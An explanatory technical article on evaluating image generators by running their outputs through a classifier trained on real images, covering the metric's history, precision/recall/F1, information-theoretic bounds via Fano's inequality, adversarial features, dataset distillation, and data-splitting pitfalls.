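# Scoring generated images with a classifier to test whether they carry class information

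## What the test is and where it came from

An image generator given a class name, such as "melanoma" or "goldfish", should produce pictures that show that class. A common test is to run the generated pictures through a separate image classifier, trained on real images of the same classes, and count how often its label matches the class requested. Researchers have used this score for about a decade to compare generators and to screen synthetic training data. More recently, they have also used it to check that a model can no longer generate something its developers tried to remove.

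Suppose an evaluator asks a generator for 100 images each of frogs, deer and horses, then runs a classifier trained on photographs of the three animals over all 300. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Requested | Labelled frog | Labelled deer | Labelled horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Deer | 2 | 90 | 8 |
| Horse | 0 | 3 | 97 |

Such a table is a confusion matrix. The diagonal holds the matches, 267 of 300, for an accuracy of 89%. The other cells count each kind of mismatch, and here the classifier labelled 15 images meant to be frogs as horses. A mismatch like this can occur because the generator drew the wrong animal. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) built a set of 60,000 generated images covering the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They noticed that one of their generators occasionally drew bulls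 when the prompt asked for bullfrogs. A classifier with no "bull" category has to assign such an image to another class.

After correcting the errors they found, Khan and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 images per class with 17 different classifiers. The best classifier gave the requested label to 96.86% of the generated images, compared with 98.83% for real CIFAR-10 test photographs. The weakest scored 74.32% on the generated images and 81.67% on the photographs. Both classifiers were given the same generated images, so the score depends on the classifier as well as the generator. *Beyond Realism* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging generated data by classifier performance, states that its own scores also depend on both.

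### The parts of the test

A conditional generator produces an image from a class label or a text prompt naming a class. One of the two families most relevant here is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise and a label into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real.

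A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, turns noise into an image step by step, guided by a label or prompt. Users can raise the guidance scale to make the images follow the prompt more closely, but Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* that this also tends to reduce variety. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025), raising the scale from 0 to 2 to 10 made small generated images visibly more saturated.

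The scoring classifier is the separate model that labels the generated images. Its answer is counted as correct when it matches the requested label, which is the class the generator was supposed to draw. Nobody checks what the image actually shows, so if the generator draws a bull for "bullfrog", the correct answer is still "frog".

The real-to-synthetic score is the accuracy or F1 of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones. Evaluators usually compare it with a real baseline, the same classifier's result on real images that neither the classifier nor the generator trained on. The synthetic-to-real score is the accuracy or F1 of a classifier trained on generated images and tested on real ones. It measures how much a classifier can learn from the generated images, which also depends on how varied they are.

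### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a single number for the whole table. Precision and recall describe one class at a time. For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ (true positives) be the number of images requested as $c$ and labelled $c$. Let $FP_c$ (false positives) be the images labelled $c$ that the evaluator requested as something else, and $FN_c$ (false negatives) the images requested as $c$ that received another label. Then

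$$P_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c}, \qquad R_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FN_c}, \qquad F1_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c + R_c}.$$

Recall is the share of images requested as frogs that the classifier labels "frog". Precision is the share of images labelled "frog" that were requested as frogs. In the invented table, frogs have a recall of 80% and a precision of 80/82, or 97.6%. Horses have a recall of 97% but a precision of only 80.8%, because the classifier labels some images requested as other animals "horse".

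F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020), a tutorial on performance metrics, traces the measure to Van Rijsbergen. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs, so F1 is hard to inflate by raising only one of them. A generator that drew a perfect horse for every request would have 100% recall for horses but 33% precision, giving an F1 of 0.50, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67.

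Macro F1 averages the class scores with equal weight. For $C$ classes,

$$\text{Macro } F1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F1_c.$$

The three animals have F1 scores of 0.879, 0.909 and 0.882, so the macro F1 is 0.890, the same as the accuracy to three decimals. The two figures are often this close when the evaluator requests equal numbers of each class, but they can differ more when class sizes are unequal. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a three-class example with 100 cases in which a classifier finds only half of a minority class; its accuracy is 80.0% and its macro F1 is 75.7%.

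A second formula has the same name. It averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes their harmonic mean. On the animal table the difference is harmless (0.895 instead of 0.890), but Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that the gap can reach 0.5 and that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently.

In research on image generators, "precision" and "recall" also have another meaning. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in some feature space, and recall is roughly the share of the real images' range that the generated ones cover. Khan and colleagues report a precision of 0.244 and a recall of 0.263 in this sense, on the same dataset where their best classifier reached a macro F1 of 96.83%. These figures do not conflict, because they measure different things.

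### Odena, Olah and Shlens's "discriminability"

Odena, Olah and Shlens (2017) developed the test while trying to make GANs generate images of all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their paper, *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, first circulated in 2016. They wanted to know whether their 128×128-pixel images contained anything that smaller images would not. Software can easily enlarge a small image by interpolating between its pixels, but the result is blurry, so they needed a measure that would rise with real detail and not with pixel count alone.

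"Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs" measured the share of generated samples to which a pretrained Inception network, an ImageNet classifier, gave the requested label. It called the property "discriminability" and the number "Inception accuracy". The paper used 100 separate GANs, each generating ten classes, because image quality fell when one model had to learn more classes. Each discriminator also had to name the class of every image, and this built-in classifier could itself favor images that other classifiers find easy.

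Odena and colleagues shrank generated images to a lower resolution, enlarged them again and passed them to the Inception classifier. They did the same with real ImageNet training images.

| Resolution kept | Generated images, 128×128 model | Real training images |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 5.0% | 24% |
| 64×64 | 7.0% | 54% |
| 128×128 | 10.1% | 81% |
| 256×256 | – | 81% |

Shrinking the generated images to 32 pixels cut accuracy in half, so the larger images contained extra information that Inception could use. The difference between 64 and 128 pixels is less certain, because each accuracy figure for generated images varies by about 2 points either way across ten subsets of images. (The paper reports a 38% loss of accuracy at 64 pixels, but a fall from 10.1% to 7.0% is about 31%.) Accuracy was higher at 128 pixels than at 32 for 84.4% of the classes. The researchers also enlarged generated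 images to 256 pixels and found that extra pixels alone did not help.

The generator's full-size samples scored 10.1%, less than half of what real photographs scored after shrinking to 32 pixels. The 81% at the top of the column for real images is not quite a real baseline as defined above, because those photographs came from ImageNet's training set, but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters.

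Odena and colleagues took the falling accuracy as a sign that the shrunken images contained "less class information". Class information is the information an image contains about its requested label, and researchers still usually run the test to measure it.

Another measure based on the same network already existed. Salimans and colleagues had proposed the Inception score in 2016:

$$IS = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right]\right).$$

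Here $p(y|x)$ is the set of class probabilities that Inception assigns to a generated image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of those probabilities over all generated images. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. The score is high when Inception labels individual images confidently and the labels vary across the set.

This formula does not use the requested label, so a generator that swapped tench and goldfish could keep its Inception score while its accuracy on both classes fell to zero. Odena and colleagues gave this as one reason for preferring accuracy. They also pointed out that accuracy is easier to interpret than an exponentiated divergence and can be computed for each class. For example, the *GenSyn10* dataset has an Inception score of 8.77, against roughly 11.2 for real CIFAR-10 images, but neither score shows how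 many frog images the classifier got wrong. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, list another weakness: small changes in the Inception network's weights can shift the score considerably.

### One procedure, several names

Shmelkov and colleagues paired the procedure, which they called "GAN-test", with its reverse, "GAN-train". GAN-test scores a classifier trained on real images on generated ones, while GAN-train scores a classifier trained on generated images on real ones. A year later Ravuri and Vinyals presented the reverse measure as the Classification Accuracy Score, and Borji reviews it under that name in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021). As text-to-image models replaced GANs in much of this research, researchers applied the test to the newer models. *Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) used pretrained classifiers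 to check Stable Diffusion's images, and Fan and colleagues reported a macro F1 score, which they called "recognizability".

Recent papers use still more names. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, write "Real→Synth" and "Synth→Real". In broader research on synthetic data, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses "R2S" and treats the score as a measure of fidelity, though it acknowledges that some earlier work treated it as a measure of usefulness.

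| Name | Used by | Scoring classifier | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability, Inception accuracy | Odena and colleagues | Pretrained Inception-v3 | Accuracy |
| GAN-test | Shmelkov and colleagues | Network trained on the generator's own training set | Accuracy |
| Recognizability | Fan and colleagues | Pretrained ImageNet vision transformer | Macro F1 |
| Real→Synth | Adamkiewicz and colleagues | ResNet-50 trained on real images | Accuracy |

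The third column deserves careful reading because some evaluators download an existing classifier, while others train one on the same images the generator learned from, and results from the two set-ups are not interchangeable.

People now use the score for different decisions. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compare it with the synthetic-to-real score to judge whether text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 can supply training data for classifiers. In work on concept erasure, a low score can be the goal. Developers alter a text-to-image model so that it stops drawing an object, then check that accuracy has fallen sharply for that class and stayed high for the rest. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) does this with a pretrained ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes, including cassette players and French horns. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) generates 500 images per object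 and calls the result an "attack success rate". After "tench", a kind of fish, was removed, the classifier found a tench in 0.0% of the images requested under that name, while the rate for the nine other classes was 99.5%.

That is good evidence about the prompt tested but weaker evidence about the concept. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) objects that the usual protocol checks only a single class name. A model that has supposedly lost "vehicle" should also fail to draw a "car" or a "red car", but measuring accuracy on the word "vehicle" doesn't test this.

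In medical imaging, the test can serve as a screen before generated images enter a training set. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They mixed 1,000 of its images with 360 real images of benign lesions and gave them to an existing classifier that had ranked among the top entries in a melanoma detection competition. The classifier labelled 833 of the generated images as melanoma and all the real images as benign. With melanoma as the positive class, those counts give a recall of 83.3%, a precision of 100% and an F1 of 0.909. Only the recall describes the generator, because the perfect precision comes from how the classifier handled the real benign images.

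The same classifier recognized 1,048 of 1,061 real melanomas, or 98.8%. Lin and colleagues regard recognition by a strong classifier as necessary but not sufficient for generated images to be useful in training. They judged 83.3% high enough to proceed and added 6,500 generated melanomas to a training set of about 20,000 real images.

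## Why a classifier's score is taken as a measure of class information

Odena and colleagues took a lower Inception accuracy as a sign of "less class information" because a classifier can't beat chance without information about the class. Suppose an evaluator requests ten classes equally often. If the images contain no information about the requested class, any classifier will match about 10% of the requests over many images. If a classifier matches 80%, the images must contain some information about the requested class.

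Neuroscientists use the same argument. They train a classifier to use activity in a region of a person's brain to predict what the person was looking at. *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* (Zheng and Benjamini, 2016) explains that above-chance accuracy indicates that the region represents information about what the person saw, because an uninformative signal cannot produce such accuracy.

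A classifier's score is evidence of class information only if it is above chance, the best score a classifier could get without looking at the images. With ten equally common classes, chance is 10%. But if 90% of the requests are for melanoma, a classifier can score 90% by always answering "melanoma". If every request is for melanoma, the label is already known, so the images cannot add information about it. This was the case for Lin and colleagues' generated melanomas. Their recognition rate is informative only because the same classifier did not also label the real benign lesions as melanoma.

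The classifier must also not have been trained on the images it scores. A large network can memorize arbitrary labels for images of pure noise, then reach 100% accuracy on those same images.

### How many bits a score guarantees

Information theory measures in bits how much the images reveal. Let $Y$ be the requested label and $X$ the image. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the image, and $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference between them:

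$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of $K$ equally likely classes takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or 3.32 bits for ten classes, so the images cannot carry more than that about the label. The mutual information between the image and the label is zero only when the two are statistically independent.

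Computing directly how much class information the images carry would require the probability of every possible image under every label. An inequality that Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s gives a minimum for that amount from a classifier's accuracy.

Let $\hat{Y}$ be the classifier's answer and $e$ its error rate. Someone who knows only $\hat{Y}$ can work out the requested label by asking two questions. The first is whether the classifier was right, and the answer is worth at most $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits. If it was right, nothing remains to be settled. If it was wrong, which happens a fraction $e$ of the time, the label is one of the $K-1$ other classes, and finding it takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore limited:

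$$H(Y|\hat{Y}) \le H(e) + e\log_2(K-1).$$

The classifier computed its answer from the image alone, so the answer cannot contain more information about the label than the image does. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call this step the data-processing inequality. With equally likely classes, it gives

$$I(X;Y) \ge \log_2 K - H(e) - e\log_2(K-1).$$

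For ten classes and 80% accuracy, the minimum is 3.32 − 0.72 − 0.63, or about 1.97 bits. At 10% accuracy it is zero, as it must be under the basic argument. Scarlett and Cevher also give a simpler, looser version, which gives a minimum of 1.66 bits at 80% accuracy.

The formula can be applied to the scores of Khan and colleagues' *GenSyn10* dataset and to Odena and colleagues' ImageNet experiment:

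| Images scored | Classes | Accuracy | Minimum information | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GenSyn10*, best classifier | 10 | 96.86% | 3.02 bits | 3.32 bits |
| *GenSyn10*, weakest classifier | 10 | 74.32% | 1.69 bits | 3.32 bits |
| ImageNet GANs, 128×128 | 1,000 | 10.1% | 0.54 bits | 9.97 bits |
| ImageNet GANs, shrunk to 32×32 | 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.21 bits | 9.97 bits |
| Real ImageNet images, 128×128 | 1,000 | 81% | 7.37 bits | 9.97 bits |

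The two *GenSyn10* rows describe the same images, which carry at least 3.02 bits of class information. The weaker classifier gives a lower minimum because it recovers less of that information. A better classifier can raise the minimum, but the amount of information in the images doesn't depend on which classifier is used.

This complicates the comparison between resolutions. Shrinking an image cannot add information about its label, so the small versions carry no more than the originals. But the fall from 0.54 to 0.21 bits is in the guaranteed minimum, so the true loss could be larger or smaller. Shrinking also lowered Inception's accuracy on real photographs, perhaps partly because it was trained mostly on sharp pictures.

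Zheng and Benjamini warn that Fano's minimum can be a vast underestimate. One reason is that it uses only the number of errors, not their pattern. An evaluator can get a higher minimum by calculating the mutual information between the rows and columns of the whole confusion matrix, but a matrix based on few images will show some association by chance.

*A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (2018) gives an example in which a classifier correctly labels every case from the last class and half the cases from each other class, and assigns the remaining cases to the last class. With five classes, the accuracy is 60%, and Fano's formula guarantees at least 0.55 bits of class information. The full table of true and predicted classes guarantees 0.97 bits, because it shows that four of the classifier's five possible answers are always correct.

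### Three meanings of "class information"

Mutual information measures everything that could be learned about the label from the image, even by a program written for that purpose. People who say that an image "carries class information" often mean something narrower, perhaps that a classifier trained on real images can recover the label, or that a person would see the class in the picture. A good photograph of a frog carries class information in all three senses, but a generated image may do so in only one or two.

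An off-by-one error in a list of class numbers could make a generator always draw the next class on the CIFAR-10 list. Asked for a frog, it would draw a horse, and asked for a truck, the last class, it would draw an airplane, the first. Anyone who knows the pattern could recover every request from the images, so they carry all 3.32 bits of class information. But a person shown the "frog" would see a horse, and a classifier that recognizes every object correctly would give the images a score of 0%, because none of them shows the requested class.

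Fano's formula gives a lower bound of only 0.15 bits here, because knowing that the classifier is always wrong rules out just one of the ten classes. The problem is obvious in the confusion matrix, where all the images in each row fall into a single cell beside the diagonal.

A second imaginary generator draws a random landscape whatever the request, then makes a few corner pixels very slightly brighter or darker, in a different pattern for each of the ten classes. A program that knows the patterns can recover every label, so these images also carry 3.32 bits of class information. A classifier trained on photographs hasn't been trained on the patterns and scores about 10%, and people can't see the requested class. The confusion matrix doesn't reveal the information either, because the classifier's answers are unrelated to the requests.

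The difference between the first two meanings can be written with Bayes' rule, as Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, do for the reverse test. A generator that draws image $x$ for label $y$ with probability $p_\theta(x|y)$ implies its own rule for working backwards from images to labels:

$$p_\theta(y|x) = \frac{p_\theta(x|y)\,p(y)}{p_\theta(x)}.$$

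Real images have their own rule, $p(y|x)$. Mutual information depends only on how definite the generator's rule is, whereas the real-to-synthetic score depends on whether the classifier, which approximates the real rule, gives the requested labels. The generator that draws the next class has a perfectly definite rule, but that rule gives a different label from the real one every time.

### Usable information

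*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of mutual information for observers with limited computing power. One example is a set of intercepted messages in code. Under Shannon's theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans in full, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. For anyone who cannot break the code, the usable information is close to zero.

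Their definition begins with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader may use. Each rule $f$ takes an image $x$, or no image ($\varnothing$), and gives a probability to every label. The usable information is the improvement that the image makes to the best available prediction:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

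The quantity $-\log_2 f[x](y)$ is a penalty that grows as the rule gives the correct label a lower probability. "Inf" means the lowest average penalty that any rule in the set $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve. The set must also include rules that ignore the image, so that seeing the image never makes the best prediction worse. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible rule, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If the image and label are independent, the result is zero for any permitted set.

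Processing can increase usable information even though it cannot increase mutual information. For example, decoding a message makes its contents usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about neural network representations. A representation can contain a label in a form too complicated for a linear predictor to extract, so little of its information about the label is linearly usable even when the total is high.

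The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ matters for the test. If the set contains every network of a certain size, the label is usable in the images from the next-class generator. A network trained on those images and their requested labels would learn that a picture of a horse means "frog". Such a network could probably learn the corner code too. To measure what a classifier can recover using only what it learned from real images, the set should contain that one finished classifier, $r$, along with all the fixed guesses that ignore the image. For $K$ equally likely classes, the definition then becomes

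$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \max\Big(0,\ \log_2 K - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 r(y|x)\big]\Big).$$

Both imaginary generators now get zero, as they should under this meaning of class information.

This measure uses the classifier's probabilities, whereas accuracy uses only its top answer. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a classifier can reach 100% accuracy whether it gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 or 1.0. With ten classes, the usable information is 2.35 bits in the first case and 3.32 in the second. However, the measure also penalizes overconfidence heavily. A classifier that is right 80% of the time can have zero usable information if it gives the correct label a probability of one in a million whenever it is wrong. By Fano's formula, the same accuracy still implies at least 1.97 bits of mutual information. In their experiments on the reverse test, Ravuri and Vinyals found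 little practical benefit in replacing accuracy with a score that accounts for confidence.

### Signals that classifiers detect and people miss

A high score suggests a person would also see the class, but there is good evidence that classifiers use patterns people do not notice. Much of this evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether those changes are meaningless or contain patterns that also help classify ordinary photographs.

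They took training photographs from CIFAR-10 and chose a target class for each. They then altered each photograph slightly until a standard classifier gave it the target label, and relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained new classifiers on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

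| Training images | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on real photographs, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Every dog in that dataset might be labelled "cat", so a classifier that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than four times chance, so it must have learned something else that real cats have in common. With random targets, a small amount of the visible content could have helped the classifier, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. They call the hidden patterns "non-robust features", which go with a class in real photographs but can be reversed by a small change to the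 image.

A generator that produced these altered images could get a high real-to-synthetic score even though a person would see the wrong class in nearly all of them. A different scoring classifier might not expose the problem, because adversarial changes made for one network often work on others. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to different networks learning similar non-robust features.

This shows that the score can differ from human perception, but not how often it does in practice. Ilyas and colleagues adjusted their images directly against a classifier, which most generators do not do. Odena and colleagues' GANs came closer because they had built-in classifiers. Some adversarial changes also contain no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed examples from which a new classifier cannot learn to label real images.

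People may also be able to detect some of these signals. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people had to guess which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images tested. But guessing a computer's answer is easier than seeing the class unprompted, so this result is only partial evidence that people see what a classifier detects.

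### Distilled images

Dataset distillation is another way to compare what classifiers recognize with what images look like. It compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class by adjusting the pixels until the images are useful for training a classifier. The process doesn't require these images to look like photographs, and they often don't.

In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on real CIFAR-10 photographs and ran them on 100 images from each of four distillation methods. Accuracy reached 100% for two methods and fluctuated around 70% to 80% for the other two. Accuracy on the distilled images stopped improving about halfway through training, while accuracy on real test photographs was still rising. They concluded that the distilled images contain class patterns that networks learn early in training on real data.

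For one of the two methods with perfect scores, Yang and colleagues started from real photographs, because starting from random values produced images that looked almost uniformly gray. Some of what the classifiers recognized may therefore have been left over from the photographs.

The distilled images also differed from photographs in ways that recognition did not reveal. Some had pixel values outside the normal 0 to 1 range. For one method, forcing those values into range reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on the images from 58% to 44%, so part of their useful content depended on values that no photograph contains.

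Later research gives more reason for caution about images designed for a classifier to recognize. A method called SRe²L adjusts synthetic images until a classifier trained on real photographs recognizes them. It then replaces each image's class name with "soft labels", the probabilities that the classifier assigns to all the classes. In *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained new classifiers on ten of these images per class, with and without soft labels. With soft labels, the new classifiers reached 39.4% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs and 31.1% on ImageNet. Without them, accuracy fell to 10.9% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, and 1.1% on ImageNet.

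Most of the useful information seems to have come from the soft labels. *DD-Ranking* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about distillation in general, finding that randomly chosen real images with soft labels usually outperformed the distilled images from baseline methods.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers train the new classifier. Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Distillation via Drifting*, used a different training recipe and got 8.1% accuracy on ImageNet from SRe²L images with ordinary labels. Their own images, designed to match the range of real images in each class rather than to score well with a classifier, reached 27.0%. They argue that images optimized against a classifier inherit its biases. Such images can be easy for that classifier to recognize but of little use for training another one to recognize real photographs.

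### What high and low scores establish

Shang and colleagues also found that labels from a classifier trained on real photographs became less useful for training a second classifier as distilled images moved further from real ones. From this indirect evidence, they inferred that the first classifier was labelling the images less reliably. They illustrate the problem with a simple model in which each of two classes is a bell curve, and a classifier fitted to one pair of curves performs worse on a shifted pair.

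Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement to tell real cats from real dogs. Cats average −1, dogs average +1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier puts its dividing line at 0 and is right 84% of the time. Now suppose a generator adds 1 to the measurement for both animals, perhaps by making every image brighter. The original classifier now classifies half of the cats and 98% of the dogs correctly, for an average of 74%. The two groups are still as far apart as before, and a classifier with its line at 1 would again be right 84% of the time. The score has fallen by ten points, but the images have lost no class information in Shannon's sense.

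A score below the real baseline therefore shows that this classifier recovers less class information from the generated images than from real ones, but not that the information is missing. Even a score at chance does not show that. For example, the score for "tench" after FlowErase-RL is 0.0%, but those images could still differ from the rest in some feature the classifier does not use.

An evaluator can look for such a feature by training a new classifier on some of the generated images, labeled with the requested classes, and testing it on other images from the same generator. If the new classifier beats chance, the images carry information about the request, even if the original classifier could not use it. This test would detect the information in the next-class generator's images and, with enough training images, probably the corner code too. If the new classifier also fails, the evaluator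 has stronger evidence that the images carry no such information, but not proof, because a more capable classifier might succeed.

A score clearly above chance supports the firmer conclusion that the images contain information about the requested label, and that a classifier can recover it using what it learned from real images. The score does not identify the source of that information, which could be the animal itself, a shortcut such as the grass behind it, or a pattern that no person would notice.

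## How to run the test

The test uses real images to train the generator, train the scoring classifier and measure the real baseline. An evaluator who controls all three steps should use different images for each, because images that either model has already learned from can distort the score. For example, *Beyond Real Data* (2025), a study of how much synthetic data to add to a training set, set aside 50,000 images for a diffusion model, a separate set for training classifiers and another 5,000 for validation.

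The validation images are for decisions such as when to stop training the classifier. Using the baseline images for those decisions tends to make the baseline slightly too high.

### Dividing the real images by source

Dividing the images at random is not enough when many of them come from the same source. A brain scan, for example, produces a stack of cross-sections called slices, and slices from one patient share the same anatomy, tumor and scanner settings. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect of splitting up patients' slices in a public collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients. They trained four kinds of neural network to distinguish three types of tumor, first keeping each patient's slices in the same part of the data, then assigning slices individually, which put 224 of the patients in more than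 one part. Mean recall on the test slices was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher when slices were assigned individually.

The overlap came from different pictures of the same people, so a search for duplicate images would not have revealed it. Li and Oluwadare screened all 4.7 million pairs of slices and found no exact copies and little sign of near-duplicates from different patients.

An inflated baseline makes generated images look worse than they are. One of the networks, a ResNet-50, had a mean recall of 93.9% on new patients and 98.2% when the same patients could appear in both the training and test sets. If generated scans scored 90%, they would seem about 8 points worse than real ones using the inflated baseline, but only about 4 points worse using the new-patient baseline.

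Public datasets often come with a train-test split that has this flaw. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images in one brain-tumor collection back to the original patients. For 95.5% of these images, the training set contained another slice from the same patient. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* reports that one version of a well-known collection of retinal scans had 92% overlap between its training and test sets.

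The same problem can arise with only two images per person. *Model validation in machine learning* describes a scenario with 200 patients and one record for each eye. Accuracy is 95.0% when the split can separate a patient's two records, and 81.5% when it keeps them together.

For medical images, the evaluator should normally divide the data by patient. If the data come from several hospitals and the classifier is supposed to work at others, dividing by hospital is stricter. For ordinary photographs, the equivalent is to keep each photographer's pictures together, or at least the pictures from a single shoot.

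### Choosing and training the classifier

An evaluator can download a classifier or train one. A downloaded classifier is often more accurate than one trained on a small dataset, and other researchers can repeat the test with the same model. Training a classifier gives the evaluator control over its training images and the classes it can predict.

The choice can change the result considerably. Six of the 17 classifiers that Khan and colleagues ran on *GenSyn10* show the range:

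| Classifier | Real CIFAR-10 photographs | Generated images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 98.83% | 96.86% | 1.97 |
| ResNet-152 | 97.70% | 95.57% | 2.13 |
| ViT-Base/16 | 94.97% | 92.77% | 2.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.05% | 84.99% | 9.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.66% | 84.73% | 8.93 |
| MNASNet | 81.67% | 74.32% | 7.35 |

ViT-Base/16 and MobileNetV2 are within a point of each other in accuracy on real photographs, but almost eight points apart on generated images. High accuracy on real images therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work well on generated ones.

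Khan and colleagues found that transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other, generally did better than older convolutional networks. They took this as support for the transformer design. But ResNet-152, an older convolutional network, lost only 2.1 points.

Seven of their classifiers were versions made for CIFAR-10's original 32×32 images, and each lost between 7.4 and 9.1 points. The other ten were first trained on larger photograph collections and were given the CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224×224. Nine of these lost between 1.8 and 4.3 points, and MNASNet lost more. Earlier training or image size may therefore matter more than network design, but this comparison can't separate the effect of earlier training from that of image size.

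It makes sense to use at least two classifiers with different training histories and report both scores. The evaluator should choose them by their results on real validation images, before running them on generated ones. Otherwise, the evaluator could choose a classifier to get a *GenSyn10* score of either 85% or 97%.

### Measuring the real baseline

Once the classifier is trained, the evaluator runs it on the held-out real images to get a baseline score. A score of 85% on generated images is impressive if the baseline is 86%, but much less so if the baseline is 99%.

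The baseline in Lin and colleagues' melanoma test probably falls short of this standard. It was 98.8% on 1,061 real images, compared with 83.3% for the generated melanomas. They had selected the same number of melanoma images from a 2018 collection to train the generator, so the baseline probably reused those images.

The classifier had probably seen them too. Its competition score, 0.9490, matches that of the winning 2020 entry. *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020) describes that entry, whose models were trained on competition images from 2018, 2019 and 2020. The 98.8% may therefore be too high, and the gap of 15.5 points may overstate how much harder the generated melanomas were to recognize.

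Ha and colleagues' system combines 18 models by ranking all the images in a batch and averaging the ranks. That works well for a competition that scores the ordering of images, but it is a problem when the classifier is borrowed for this test, because an image's rank depends on the other images in the batch. Replacing real melanomas with generated ones could change the scores of the benign images. To label each image yes or no, an evaluator should instead average the models' probabilities and choose the cutoff on real validation images.

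Most of the 18 models also distinguish nine diagnoses, including other skin cancers. Lin and colleagues reduced the classifier's output to "melanoma" and "benign". This simplifies the result but hides which other diagnosis the classifier gave when it did not label a generated melanoma as melanoma.

### Generating the images

Before generating any images, the evaluator should fix the number of images per class, the prompts, the guidance scale and the random seeds, which determine the starting noise. Khan and colleagues calculated each seed from the generator's name, the class, the prompt and one overall seed. This avoids choosing each seed by hand and lets anyone with the same software try to reproduce a particular image.

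The score should include every generated image, even the bad ones. Suppose a generator's images match the requested class 80% of the time, and the evaluator replaces each mismatch with one new attempt. The score rises to 96%, because 80% of the replacements also match, but the generator is no better.

*GenSyn10* is a partly selected sample, because Khan and colleagues' corrections included regenerating a small number of off-target images and adding scientific names to the bullfrog prompts. These are sensible steps in building a dataset, and they probably had little effect on the score. Still, the 96.86% score is for the corrected dataset, and the generators' raw output might have scored slightly lower.

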